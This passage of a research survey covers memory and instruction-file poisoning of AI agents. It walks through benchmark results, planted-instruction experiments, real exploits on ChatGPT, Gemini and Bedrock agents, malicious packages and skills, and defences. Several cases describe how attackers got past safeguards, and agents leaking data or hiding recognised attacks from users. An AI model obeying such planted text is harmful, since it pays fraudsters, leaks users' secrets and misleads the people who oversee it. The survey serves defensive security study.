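A run is one complete pass through a trajectory, and it counts as affected if the agent carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later session. The retrieval rate here covers all later sessions, including those in runs where the system had stored nothing, so the share of later tasks affected is the retrieval rate times the use rate. For A-MEM before optimisation, this is 0.90 × 0.23 ≈ 0.21. Multiplying by the write rate as well would count the failed writes twice.

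Four of the five systems stored the attacker's text in almost every run, although the rate is high partly because the benchmark also counts fragments. The differences appeared after storage. In one banking run, Graphiti had stored the text exactly, but its search returned extracted facts that omitted it. Mem0's extraction, however, often dropped the text before storage.

Optimising the text helped the attacker at different stages in different systems. With Mem0, more of the text survived being written to memory. With Letta, storage and recall changed little, but the agent followed the entry almost three times as often. In the session where the text arrived, optimisation lowered the attack's success rate from 23 to 4 per cent with Graphiti and from 21 to 10 per cent with Mem0, although it increased the effect on later tasks. A tester who looked only at that first session would have concluded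 that the attack had become weaker.

In Letta, the damage also seems to be concentrated in a minority of runs. Before optimisation, the attack affected 17 per cent of runs and 15 per cent of all later tasks. Unless the affected runs were unusually long, the agent must have carried out the attacker's aim in most of their later sessions. This would fit Letta's design if the text had reached its core memory.

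The results also depend on the model. Yang and colleagues gave the same optimised texts to three other models. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta recalled the attacker's text in every later session, but the agent acted on it in only 15 per cent of them. Graphiti had the smallest share of affected tasks with all four models.

### How a planted entry multiplies

Yang and colleagues distinguish two ways the attacker's text can reach a later session. In persistence, the system retrieves an entry saved during the session in which the text arrived. In propagation, it retrieves another entry that also contains the text, either one created later or a previously harmless one that the system has since rewritten.

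In the clerk's case, the assistant might recall the false account and pay an invoice into it. At the end of that session, the memory writer might store that the company paid invoice 117 to account 4471. This entry would be accurate and have no visible connection to the PDF. The next search could return both entries, and the second would seem to confirm the first. Deleting the first entry would leave the payment record in place. Lin and colleagues describe a study of a similar effect, called Zombie Agents, in which later memory updates renewed the attacker's text and kept unauthorised behaviour going.

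With the plain attack, 60 to 82 per cent of the sessions that recalled the attacker's text recalled only original entries, depending on the memory system. Another 13 to 32 per cent recalled both original and later entries, and at most 8 per cent recalled only later entries. With the optimised attack, the share that recalled only original entries fell to 37 to 63 per cent. MemoryDojo's memory writer does not receive the recalled entries, so the spread of the attacker's text to later entries is not simply the result of copying.

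Yang and colleagues suggest that several entries with the same message make a malicious instruction look like an established practice, which could explain why use and propagation rose together. Greater use could also increase propagation, because an agent that follows an entry more often produces more records of doing so, and the experiment did not distinguish between these explanations.

### Tasks in other domains

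The mixed trajectories show whether an entry about one kind of work affects another, such as whether an agent makes the attacker's bank transfer while comparing rental cars. Entries affected other kinds of work in four of the five systems, but not often. With Letta, the optimised attack affected 38 per cent of later tasks in its own domain and 6 per cent of those in other domains. The figures were 22 and 4 per cent for A-MEM, and 11 per cent and zero for Graphiti.

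Recall explains only part of this gap. Letta recalled the attacker's text almost as often in other domains (55 per cent compared with 58), but the use rate fell from 66 to 12 per cent. As in the experiment by Pulipaka and colleagues, models mostly ignored a planted entry that did not suit the task.

In four of the five systems, the attack also affected a smaller share of tasks after more than 30 sessions than in the first ten. Letta was again the exception, with the share staying at around 15 per cent.

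### A store that is already in use

Most of these runs began with an empty store, which favours the attacker. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the mixed trajectories, but filled the store with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation (some 500 messages) before the attacker's text arrived. The table compares the results with those for an empty store, in per cent.

| Memory system | Retrieval rate: empty → filled | Later tasks affected: empty → filled | Runs affected: empty → filled |
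|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70 → 38 | 8.2 → 4.7 | 47 → 31 |
| Graphiti | 13 → 5 | 2.7 → 1.5 | 25 → 13 |
| Letta | 56 → 8 | 14.3 → 0 | 38 → 0 |
| Mem0 | 38 → 19 | 6.4 → 2.6 | 32 → 22 |
| Memora | 74 → 44 | 8.4 → 5.3 | 60 → 45 |

The systems stored the text about as often as before but recalled it much less often. With A-MEM and Memora, the use rate barely changed, so the attack became less effective almost entirely because the search had more entries to choose from. Letta changed the most, going from the largest share of affected tasks to none. Its existing entries may have kept the attacker's text out of core memory.

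A related test supports the same conclusion. Letta's share of affected tasks fell from 46 to 7 per cent when the optimised text arrived halfway through a single-domain trajectory instead of in the first session. Mem0's rose slightly, from 21 to 25 per cent, so a fuller store does not protect every system.

A company's assistant may therefore be most exposed in its first weeks. Each later task carries less risk, but the risk adds up over many tasks. Memora's rate was 5.3 per cent of tasks but 45 per cent of runs, with an average of about 21 later sessions per run.

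### From simulations to real use

Neither experiment shows how often a planted entry would affect a real user. Pulipaka and colleagues designed half their requests to relate to the entry, whereas a real user might rarely raise the subject. Suppose 1 in 20 of the clerk's sessions concerns payments to this supplier. The attack would then affect about 3 per cent of sessions, given GPT-5.5's end-to-end rate of 58 per cent for related requests and zero for unrelated ones. That would still be enough for the fraudster, who needs only one large payment.

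The size of the store also limits what MemoryDojo's comparison can show. A-MEM saves one note per session and recalls up to five. Of the 93 single-domain trajectories, 44 had five sessions or fewer, so the limit excluded no notes. A-MEM's high retrieval rate may therefore be due more to short runs than to its design. Even the longest simulations cover far less use than a whole department would generate over years.

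The attacker's aims in MemoryDojo are also easier to recognise than the false account number in the clerk's case. A $10 transfer that nobody requested is an extra action, while the false account number changes a detail of a payment the clerk did request. Contextual assimilation suggests that an agent would follow the false number more readily, so the benchmark's rates may be too low for this kind of fraud. But no person reviewed the agent's work in these tests, and a clerk who sees the payment before it goes out might notice that the account number is new.

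The clerk's store also contains the genuine account, 8820. Neither study set out to test a planted entry against a true one that contradicts it. If the assistant recalls both, it might notice the conflict and ask about it, or it might use the newer one. Yang and colleagues leave defences to future work, along with attacks that plant text more than once.

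## Files and skills loaded at every session

If the line with the false account number were in a file that the assistant loads at the start of every session, the line would be in the context window every time the clerk asked for a payment. Many agents, especially those that write software, keep standing instructions in such files.

### Instruction files, notes and skills

An instruction file contains guidance in plain text. Claude Code reads one called CLAUDE.md, and Codex and many other coding agents read AGENTS.md. Teams use these files for things they would otherwise explain in every session, such as how to run the tests. OpenClaw also has SOUL.md, which describes the agent's persona. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), an experiment with coding agents, the software added SOUL.md and the agent's notes to the system prompt at the start of each session, and told the agent that these files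 belonged to it and that it could change them.

According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, users write CLAUDE.md, while Claude keeps its own notes in MEMORY.md and puts details in separate topic files, which it opens only when needed. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md in full, however long it is. After compaction, it rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk, so a false line about the supplier in that file would survive even if the summary dropped everything else about the supplier.

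Claude Code combines instruction files for the whole organisation, the user and the project, and adds others from subfolders when it reads files there. Recent versions read AGENTS.md if a project has no CLAUDE.md, but the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that adding a private CLAUDE.local.md silently stops them from reading AGENTS.md by default. A team that kept its security rules in AGENTS.md could lose them without noticing.

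A skill is an instruction file for one kind of task, such as paying a supplier. The agent normally loads only a skill's name and short description at first, then reads the rest when it decides to use the skill. Some agents create skills for themselves, and people also write skills or download them from public registries.

### Why these files carry more authority

AI companies train models to give some parts of the context priority over others. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's five roles, from highest priority to lowest: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. A web page the agent fetches arrives as a tool result, in the lowest role. An entry the agent looks up with a memory search tool would normally arrive there too. But project instruction files enter in the user role in Codex and Claude Code, and in the system role in six other agents,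 including OpenClaw.

The authors examined the software of 12 agents and confirmed 282 sources from which it assembles the context. They describe each source as

S = (s, ρ, σ)

where s is the text, ρ its role and σ its scope, meaning whether it applies to one session, one project or all of a user's projects. If text from source j ends up in source k, its privilege rises when

ρⱼ < ρₖ or σⱼ < σₖ

They call this context privilege escalation. Suppose the clerk's assistant opens the PDF with a tool and copies the false line into AGENTS.md. The wording stays the same, but both conditions hold because the line moves from the tool role to the user role and now loads in every session in the project instead of just one.

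Agents trust these files as if the user had written them, but Gadgil and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when the content comes from somewhere else. This trust can cause errors even without an attacker. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents can follow outdated instructions even when the code they are given contradicts them.

Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as context rather than enforced configuration, so Claude tries to follow its instructions but may fail. Short, specific instructions work best. If two rules conflict, Claude may pick one arbitrarily.

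### "Bad Memory": planted text in trusted files

Gadgil and colleagues tested what agents do with malicious text that is already in such files. They built a workspace for a fictional software engineer, with instruction files, notes and a small programming project, and ran Claude Code and Codex with two models each. They planted three kinds of text, each in the file where it would look most natural:

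- In an instruction file that loads automatically, a rule to add code that prints the user's private SSH key (a login credential) to every new program file, supposedly for a licence audit.
- In a note on preferred software, which the agent reads only if it follows a reference, an instruction to install a version of a package with known vulnerabilities.
- In a file of general behaviour rules, which the agent also has to open, a rule to recommend a particular credit card in all financial advice.

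The user then gave the agent an ordinary task, such as programming a search algorithm. The share of trials in which the agent carried out the attacker's aim is a later-effect rate, because the text was already stored. In a second test, the researchers ran the attack, then an unrelated session, then the attack again, and checked whether the planted text was still in the files. The table gives both results as percentages of ten trials per condition.

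| Model | Key: later effect | Key: text remains | Package: later effect | Package: text remains | Card: later effect | Card: text remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 40 | 50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Opus 4.7 never exposed the key or recommended the card, in these tests or in longer ones that combined different attacks. Yet the planted text remained in 29 of 30 sequences with a repeated attack, and both planted texts remained in 56 of 60 sequences with two different attacks. Planted text can persist without a later effect because the model decides separately whether to follow the text and whether to edit the file. Opus identified the credit card rule as a probable injection, ignored it, and asked the user whether to delete it, but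 the rule stayed because no user answered.

Asking is reasonable, because an agent that deletes whatever looks suspicious could remove a genuine rule. But the next session may use a weaker model. For example, a user close to a usage limit might switch from Opus to Haiku, which exposed the key in eight of ten single sessions. The researchers did not test such a switch.

The Codex models more often removed the rule about the key and replaced it with their own security rule. GPT-5.2's zero for the package is less reassuring, because the model accepted the instruction as legitimate even though it did not run the installation itself. In one case it moved the instruction from the note to AGENTS.md, which loads automatically, and told the user to install the package.

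The agent's earlier work can also make an attack more effective. In the repeated test, Haiku exposed the key in 60 per cent of first attempts and all second attempts. By the second attempt, a program file already contained the code, and the model was less likely to treat adding it to another file as suspicious. With the package, Haiku's rate fell from 80 to 10 per cent, but only because the vulnerable version was already on the computer.

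With ten trials, a 20-point difference is two runs. Each aim also had its own file, so the results can't show whether the package instruction did well because of its wording or its location.

### How outside text gets into these files

Gadgil and colleagues also tried to use outside content to make the agents overwrite their own files. They found this difficult, and suggest that the agents treat the files as more privileged. Their exploration was preliminary, and they give no rates.

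Li and colleagues had more success when they tested 1,761 routes from a less privileged source to a more privileged one. With GPT-5.5 as the model, the planted text reached its destination on 1,315 routes, and on 1,034 the agent also followed it in a new session with an unrelated request. In Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, the text reached its destination on 36 of 51 routes. These figures count routes through the software rather than attempts by realistic attackers, so they aren't write rates. The planted instructions were harmless, such as adding a greeting to the answer, and they specified the destination and the format. Many routes began in a project file or a skill, which an agent may trust more than a web page.

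An attacker who keeps trying could narrow the gap further. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) describes an email attack on personal agents in which an automated process revises the email's text based on which files changed and what the agent told the user. Testing an agent with a few attempts of fixed wording would understate what this method can do.

Agents can also load text without any persuasion because of how they find their files. An instruction file can import other files, which can import more, up to four steps in Claude Code. Claude Code asks for approval the first time a project imports files from outside the project, but someone who approves the list may not read every file on it. Some agents also search subfolders. Li and colleagues describe a maintainer who uses an agent to review a stranger's proposed changes to a project. If the proposal includes an instruction file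 deep in a subfolder, the agent may load it during the review, even if the maintainer later rejects the proposal. In other agents, a new file can replace the project's own rules.

Settings files need the same protection, because they can determine which instructions load and which commands run automatically. Check Point Research notes that any contributor with commit access can change the Claude Code settings that teammates inherit from a shared project. Of the 12 agents that Li and colleagues studied, all except Claude Code and Aider could change their own settings without approval when the user had switched off confirmation prompts.

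A sandbox restricts what a program can change and should prevent such writes, but two vulnerabilities published in February 2026 show how it can fail. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), Claude Code's sandbox did not properly protect a settings file if the file did not exist when the program started, so malicious code could create it. NVD's *CVE-2026-25723 Detail* describes a flaw in how Claude Code checked combined commands, which let attackers write to its configuration folder. Anthropic fixed the first flaw in version 2.1.2 and the second in version 2.0.55.

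### The Bochum study: little measurable effect on code

Text in a trusted file does not always change the agent's work. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) tested whether a malicious instruction file makes agents write insecure code. They gave three agent-model combinations 36 programming tasks in C and C++. For each of 12 kinds of security weakness, they wrote a moderate and a forceful file, both presenting the relevant safety checks as bad engineering. Neither file mentioned security or the particular task.

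A solution counted as secure if it compiled and withstood an input known to crash the faulty version. The share of secure solutions with a file differed from the share without one by between −8 and +6 percentage points, and was higher in four of the six comparisons. In 30 of 204 pairs of solutions to the same task, one written with a file and one without, only one solution was secure. Those 30 pairs split evenly between the two conditions, as chance variation would produce.

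The results do not contradict "Bad Memory", because the two experiments asked different things of the agent.

| | Gadgil and colleagues | Santos de Moura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text | a specific action or recommendation | general advice against a type of check |
| Success for the attacker | the agent takes the action | the finished code has the weakness |
| Without the planted text | the action would be rare | some solutions are insecure anyway |
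| Repetition | ten trials per condition | one run per task and file |

An agent that installs the specified package has done what the attacker wanted. General advice against safety checks is less certain to work, because an agent that accepts it may still include the check that matters, or may make the code insecure for an unrelated reason. Anthropic's observation that specific instructions work best is consistent with this, though nobody has compared the two kinds of text on the same tasks and models.

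The Bochum experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. The researchers treat any change of fewer than six of the 36 tasks as indistinguishable from chance, so the experiment could have missed an effect of five tasks, or about 14 percentage points. They plan to repeat each task at least three times and to add a harmless file for comparison.

They found a clearer difference in what agents tell the developer. Claude Code named the file in about two thirds of its final messages. OpenCode, with either of two other models, mentioned it almost only in its reasoning, which a developer may never read. In 18 sessions an agent called the file an attack in its reasoning, but named it in only four of the final messages. Recognizing the attack did not reliably protect the code. Compared with the run without a file, three of the 18 solutions became insecure and two became secure.

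### Poisoned experiences and skills

*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) demonstrates an attack that plants false successes among the records of past tasks that an agent consults before starting a similar one. The attack begins with a document, such as a project's README file, that contains runnable code. When the agent runs it, the code builds a store of 110 records, of which 100 are sound and 10 recommend unsafe shortcuts such as skipping validation.

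The researchers then made 12 ordinary data-analysis requests. For each one, the agent, DataInterpreter running GPT-4o, retrieved up to three records by shared words and up to three by embedding similarity, then combined the two lists. A poisoned record therefore needed to rank well in only one list. Of the 48 records retrieved, 23 (47.9 per cent) were poisoned, although poisoned records made up only 9 per cent of the store.

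This figure is a share of retrieved records, not a retrieval rate. It doesn't show how often the agent took the shortcuts, because the experiment measured only retrieval. The researchers wrote both the records and the requests by hand. The attack also works only if the agent runs code it finds in documentation.

Srivastava and He propose that the agent sign each experience it has completed, so that it can reject records from elsewhere. A signature would expose an invented success, but not a real one from which the agent learns the wrong lesson. *SkillPoison* (2026) reports that a single malicious record often fails to become a skill, because agents build skills from patterns across several tasks. Its attack uses real successes, arranging for a behaviour to succeed repeatedly in narrow circumstances so that the agent turns it into an overly general rule. For example, the agent might skip the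 second approval on all invoices because that worked for five small ones.

Turning experiences into skills can also make malicious text look cleaner. *SkillJack* (2026) tested two systems that extract skills automatically. They tended to filter out or expose openly malicious wording, but an action presented as sensible practice survived the rewriting. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (2026) likewise identifies the main risk as recurring evidence that fits the normal workflow, and recommends checking an experience's source and relevance before it becomes a skill.

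### Attacks through packages and skill registries

In 2026, Idan Habler and Amy Chang of Cisco showed how a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they choose to install, could take over Claude Code's memory. In their demonstration, a user asks Claude to set up a project, and Claude offers to install the packages the project needs from npm, a registry of JavaScript software. Once the user agrees, a package's installation script overwrites the MEMORY.md file of every project on the computer. The script also adds a command that inserts text before each of the user's prompts, and it turns automatic memory back on if the user has disabled it.

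The poisoned assistant then recommended storing a secret access key in a shared source file and gave no warning. The script wrote the files directly, so the reluctance that Gadgil and colleagues observed in agents did not protect against this.

In the version Cisco tested, the first 200 lines of MEMORY.md went into the system prompt. Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50, which gave them less authority, but a script could still change the files. Anthropic considered the user's account on the computer fully trusted, including scripts that run under it, and held users responsible for vetting what they install.

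Criminals have used similar methods. Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* (2026) reports a campaign, discovered by the security company Socket in May 2026, that used more than 34 malicious packages in three registries. The packages planted altered CLAUDE.md files and rules files for the code editor Cursor. The attackers used zero-width characters to hide instructions meant to make the assistant search for credentials and send them out. According to Phoenix Security's *TrapDoor Supply Chain Campaign*, the attacker also proposed changes to well-known open-source projects, including LangChain. Tenable describes a worm (a self-spreading program) that creates a Cursor rules file marked to apply in every conversation.

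Malicious instructions can also enter through skill registries. Snyk (2026), a security company, scanned 3,984 skills in February and confirmed 76 as malicious. It found critical problems in 534, but that number includes harmless-intent skills with careless mistakes such as exposed passwords. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit, classed 49 of 2,556 skills as likely malicious. Both shares are about 1.9 per cent, so Snyk's count does not look inflated.

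Most of these skills are designed to steal credentials, and memory is a secondary target. One example in *ClawdPwned* fills the agent's memory with the attacker's content. Snyk also describes a three-day campaign in January 2026 in which attackers used 335 malicious skills to target SOUL.md and MEMORY.md as well as passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Deleting such a skill could leave its instructions in the memory files, so Snyk advises users to check those files too. None of these counts measures how many users installed the skills or were harmed.

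### Who may write these files

A company can keep the instructions people write separate from the notes the agent writes. The agent can then record that a test takes ten minutes, for example, without needing permission to change its own rules. However, someone has to transfer useful lessons into the instructions by hand. The notes are still a risk if they also load at every session, so they should supply facts but not be able to override the rules, as Gadgil and colleagues recommend.

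Changes to instruction files, skills and settings need the same review as changes to code. The reviewer's software should display invisible characters, and the review should cover imported files and subfolders. If an agent helps with the review, it should take its instructions from the approved version of the project, not the proposed one. Santos de Moura and colleagues add that teams should run security tests on the resulting code, because a file can influence the code even when it passes the ordinary tests and the agent says nothing about the file.

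Software outside the model has to enforce read-only access, because a sentence in CLAUDE.md that forbids editing CLAUDE.md is only another instruction to the model. Claude Code's permission settings can block specified tools and file paths whatever Claude decides, and a company can distribute an organisation-wide instruction file that users cannot exclude. But a script running under the user's account may bypass the agent's settings, as Cisco's did. Having another account own the files, or running the agent in a container (an isolated environment) with read-only access to them, gives stronger protection. The protection should also cover paths where no file exists yet, because an attacker may be able to create one.

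In the clerk's case, the payment skill could be read-only and have the assistant look up the account in the company's supplier register each time. The finance department would then control both the procedure and the account number, and a supplier's PDF could not change either unless someone in the department accepted the false notice.

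## What has been seen in deployed products

Most rates from experiments come from benchmarks or imitations of products. Security researchers have shown several times that a web page or document can put a lasting entry into memory on real products and platforms. Most known attempts on actual users have taken other routes. Companies have promoted themselves through links, and criminals have planted text in agents' files through malicious packages and skills.

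### ChatGPT in 2024

In May 2024 Johann Rehberger, the security researcher behind the blog Embrace the Red, reported to OpenAI that a website could make ChatGPT store false memories. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. The blog's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes a more serious demonstration that Rehberger sent a month later.

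A user of the macOS app asked ChatGPT to look at a web page, and text on the page led ChatGPT to save to memory an instruction to leak data. In every later conversation, ChatGPT loaded an invisible image from Rehberger's server. ChatGPT added the conversation to the image's address, and the app sent that address to the server to request the image, so the server received everything the user typed and ChatGPT replied.

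OpenAI had introduced a check for unsafe image addresses in December 2023, but only in the web version. It fixed the macOS app in September 2024. The fix blocked the leak, but Rehberger noted that a website or document could still cause ChatGPT to store arbitrary memories. This fix would not have helped the clerk, because a false account number causes harm without sending anything to the attacker.

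Later demonstrations exploited the same weakness. In Embrace the Red's *AI Domination* (2025), Rehberger used a server to send commands to a compromised ChatGPT session, plant false memories in it and have it draw a picture based on them. Radware's *ZombieAgent* used a shared file. Once ChatGPT had read the file and stored its instructions, it followed them and leaked data to the attacker before answering any of the user's questions.

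### Gemini in 2025

When Rehberger tested Google's Gemini, it generally did not call sensitive tools while processing untrusted data, and this restriction seemed to include the memory tool. Embrace the Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* shows how he got around it by delaying the memory write until the user's next message.

Rehberger uploaded a document about Albert Einstein to Gemini and asked for a summary. Instructions in the document made Gemini include a command in the summary to save certain facts if the user replied with a common word such as "yes". Gemini then offered, as instructed, to say more about Einstein, and Rehberger accepted. Gemini treated the reply as the user's request to save the facts, and stored that the user was 102 years old and thought the earth was flat. When later asked for the user's age, Gemini answered 102. Dash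 and colleagues later tested this type of attack under the name "conditional command insertion".

Google received the report in December 2024. It rated the risk as low in both likelihood and impact but left open whether the product team would fix it. The rating has some basis, since the user has to upload a stranger's document, continue the conversation, and miss both the command in the summary and the notice Gemini displays when it saves something. But accounts clerks routinely open strangers' documents, and may well answer "yes" to an offer of help without rereading the summary.

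### An agent on Amazon Bedrock

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *When AI Remembers Too Much*, which describes an attack on compaction rather than on the conversation itself. For the attack, the group built a travel-booking assistant with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for developers. When a session ends, a model summarises it, and the service adds the summary to the system instructions of later sessions. Developers can keep these summaries for up to 365 days.

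In the demonstration, the attacker persuaded the user to give the assistant a link to a web page containing invisible text. The assistant fetched the page and answered normally, because the text was aimed at the model that would summarise the session. That model received the whole session, including the page, along with a default prompt instructing it never to forget any detail. The invisible text imitated the markers around the conversation, so part of it appeared to be outside the conversation, among the summariser's instructions. The summary listed the attacker's commands under an invented topic.

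Several days later, the user returned to book a trip. The assistant made the booking, but it also sent the details to the attacker's server in the URL of a web request, which the user did not see.

Unit 42 had used the default prompts and left Bedrock Guardrails, an optional filter, turned off. Amazon replied that the filter's policy against prompt attacks provides effective protection. Unit 42 agreed that Bedrock's built-in protections can stop this attack and did not consider it a flaw in the platform, but described prompt injection in general as unsolved. The filter may be less effective against the clerk's PDF, which has no forged markers or open commands to detect.

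### Fifty promotional prompts

The clearest evidence of real attempts to influence the memory of ordinary assistants comes from Microsoft (2026). Over 60 days, Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts written for this purpose, from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and law. Most of the published examples are instructions to remember a company as a trusted source or an authority on some subject. The most aggressive were meant to store whole passages of advertising copy. Microsoft attributes every case to a genuine business, including one that sold security products.

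These prompts came through links rather than text hidden in a document. A website offers a button labelled "Summarize with AI", which opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks the assistant to summarize the page and remember the company. Some companies also sent such links by email. Free tools generate the buttons, so a marketing department can add one without knowing anything about AI.

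Pre-filled prompts need different defences from malicious documents. A pre-filled prompt reaches the model as if the user had typed it, so a system that trusts the user and distrusts documents will trust the prompt. But the user can inspect the link before clicking, and a company can search its email for links that contain words such as "remember". In one of Microsoft's examples, the prompt told the assistant to read a PDF, but the request to remember was in the link, so the PDF could have been harmless.

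The 50 prompts are therefore poor evidence of how many documents contain memory attacks. But they do show that ordinary businesses want a permanent entry in the memory of customers' assistants and will try to add one without asking. A supplier could try the same thing just as easily by adding a sentence to a brochure.

Microsoft counted only attempts, so its figures don't show how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the entry or how many recommendations changed. It found that results varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours previously reported in its own assistant, Copilot, no longer occurred.

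### Cases since August 2026

Two cases from August 2026 are also demonstrations. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) examines how biased social media posts can corrupt OpenClaw's memory while the agent reads a feed for its user. The researchers used real Reddit discussions as background but ran the attack on a private copy of the social network Moltbook, so no real user saw the hostile comments. They warned OpenClaw and the skill registry ClawHub that content-selection skills can corrupt memory and still pass the screening for malicious skills.

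Forcepoint's travel assistant stored a fake booking firm in its memory after reading hidden text on a web page. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes this as a proof of concept and adds that an attacker could design the page to rank well in a search. The assistant might then find the page without the attacker sending anyone a link.

David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, was quoted in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (November 2026) as saying that attackers do not yet use memory poisoning broadly and that most examples come from researchers. This is an expert's judgement rather than a count of attacks, and such a count would be hard to make.

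### Evidence that would be missed

Suppose the clerk pays an invoice into account 4471 and the supplier complains a month later. The bank's records show that the clerk authorised the payment, so the company would probably classify the loss as ordinary invoice fraud. Kasabji points out that such an attack may involve no malware, stolen password or compromised account, which are the things security software looks for.

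To connect the payment with the PDF, an investigator would need the PDF, the entry and a record of when the assistant stored the entry, all of which may no longer exist. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, and Anthropic does not log individual members' edits to Claude's memory. A clerk who finds the wrong account number and immediately deletes it could destroy the best evidence of the attack.

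A biased recommendation is even less likely to be discovered. If the assistant keeps suggesting one software vendor, the user may assume that vendor is the market leader. Microsoft could find the 50 prompts because each was written out in a link sent by email, but a false sentence in an attachment contains nothing comparable to search for.

Missing evidence does not mean that many attacks are hidden, though. A fraudster can already email the clerk a fake notice of new bank details, and has little reason to attack the assistant's memory while that works. Manual tests by Pulipaka and colleagues on live websites show that a skilled attacker could carry out such an attack. On present evidence, a company should expect promotional attempts and treat theft through a poisoned document as possible but probably still rare.

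### What users can see, confirm and delete

If attacks are hard to detect from outside, protection depends largely on users noticing bad entries themselves. The vendors' pages describe the following controls.

| Assistant | What the user can see | When it saves | What the user can delete | Files and connected accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | a summary of memory, and sources below some answers | on request or by its own choice | individual memories; chats and files separately | connected apps can lead to new memories where OpenAI permits it |
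| Claude | every topic in memory, with its text | on request or by its own choice, with a notice for sensitive topics | individual topics or the whole memory | tasks in Cowork add to memory; chats that used linked Personal Finance accounts should not |
| Gemini | a list of saved information | when the user types an entry or asks for one in a chat | individual entries | answers can draw on connected apps directly |
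| Microsoft 365 Copilot | a list of saved memories | on explicit instruction; Microsoft advises checking the list for unfamiliar entries | individual memories, or turn the feature off | Microsoft warns that files, emails and web pages can carry memory instructions |

Rehberger recommended in 2025 that assistants ask for confirmation before they save anything. ChatGPT and Claude can still save ordinary facts on their own, and the controls their makers describe mostly let users correct entries afterwards.

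OpenAI states that ChatGPT's summary can omit details, and that the sources below an answer may not include everything that shaped it. A clerk could therefore read the whole summary and miss the false account. Deletion takes several steps because removing a chat does not necessarily remove a memory that came from it, and the file may still be in the user's library.

Users cannot easily check the rules that determine whether an email can create a memory in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, the assistant may create memories from connected apps "when permitted", but some sensitive sources, app calls and research workflows block new memories. OpenAI also says that whether Gmail and Google Drive content can create memories depends on the source and the workflow. ChatGPT can run a task whenever a new message arrives in a connected Gmail account. If such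 a task could write to memory, a stranger could create a memory just by sending an email, as in the study by Torres and colleagues.

Claude's list is more complete, and one of its rules applies to the clerk's case. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude never saves financial account numbers, even if the user asks. If the rule works as described, neither 4471 nor the genuine 8820 would enter memory, and the clerk would have to look up the account elsewhere. The fraudster could instead plant a false phone number for "confirming" bank details, which the rule does not mention.

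Anthropic lists no general exception for uploaded files, and live tests by Pulipaka and colleagues confirm that a document can trigger a write to memory. Deleting the conversation does not delete the resulting entry. Memory is now on by default for members of most organisations created since 31 October 2026, so staff at a new company may be using it without having chosen to.

Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes entries that users request, but does not make clear whether a file can still trigger one, as it did for Rehberger. Connected apps pose a related problem, because Gemini can use an email without saving any of it as an entry. Google promises only that Gemini will try to show which connected information it used. To remove this information, a user must both delete the chats that contain it and disconnect the app. Google warns that deleting the email itself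 may not affect Gemini for days.

The simplest precaution is to open a stranger's document in a chat that cannot write to memory. ChatGPT has temporary chats for this, and Claude lets users turn memory off for one chat, but the clerk has to choose the setting before sending the first message. If the clerk later saves a temporary chat in ChatGPT, it becomes a regular chat that memory can draw on.

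## Screening content before it is stored

A chat that cannot write to memory stores neither the false account nor the delivery times that the clerk may want next month. A system meant to remember only part of a document needs a filter, which developers can put in several places.

| Option | Where it sits | What it could do with the clerk's PDF |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow write policy | in the memory writer's instructions, or in software that enforces them | allow delivery times and refuse bank details |
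| Prompt hardening | in the system prompt | tell the model not to save things because a document asks for it |
| Marking external text | around the document in the context window | show the model where the supplier's text begins and ends |
| Document scanner | before the model reads the file | find planted instructions and cut them out |
| Check on candidate entries | between the memory writer and the store | judge the new account number before saving it |
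| Recall filter | between the store and the context window | drop the entry when the clerk asks for a payment |

The recall filter acts after storage, so it can catch entries that the earlier checks missed.

### Narrow write policies

Dash and colleagues recommend stating precisely what an agent may and may not store, which they call the simplest first line of defence. A rule against storing bank details, like the one Anthropic describes for Claude, works even if nobody recognises page 9 as fraudulent.

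The evidence for narrow policies is indirect because it comes from comparing OpenClaw with HERMES, which differ in more than their policies. A model may also fail to follow a policy in its prompt. Software can enforce parts of the policy, for instance by rejecting any entry that contains digits in the format of an account number. Dash and colleagues also suggest checking entries against what the agent is authorised to do, such as which web addresses it may contact. That check could catch an entry that tells the agent to send files to an unknown server, however the attacker worded it.

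### Hardened prompts and marked documents

Pulipaka and colleagues tested four defences that change only the text the model receives. All the tests used assistants that write through their own memory tool.

Simple hardening adds four short rules to the end of the system prompt. Under these rules, the model should treat instructions in files as data and should not update memory from external content unless the user confirms the information. Marking, which researchers call spotlighting, puts a label before and after the document and a reminder below it. The third defence combines these two.

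For the fourth, optimised hardening, the researchers used a method called GEPA to write the rules automatically. They tested a draft on documents containing attacks and on genuine requests to save something. A language model then read the failures and proposed a better draft. After many rounds, the best version allowed a memory write only if the user's own typed message asked for one.

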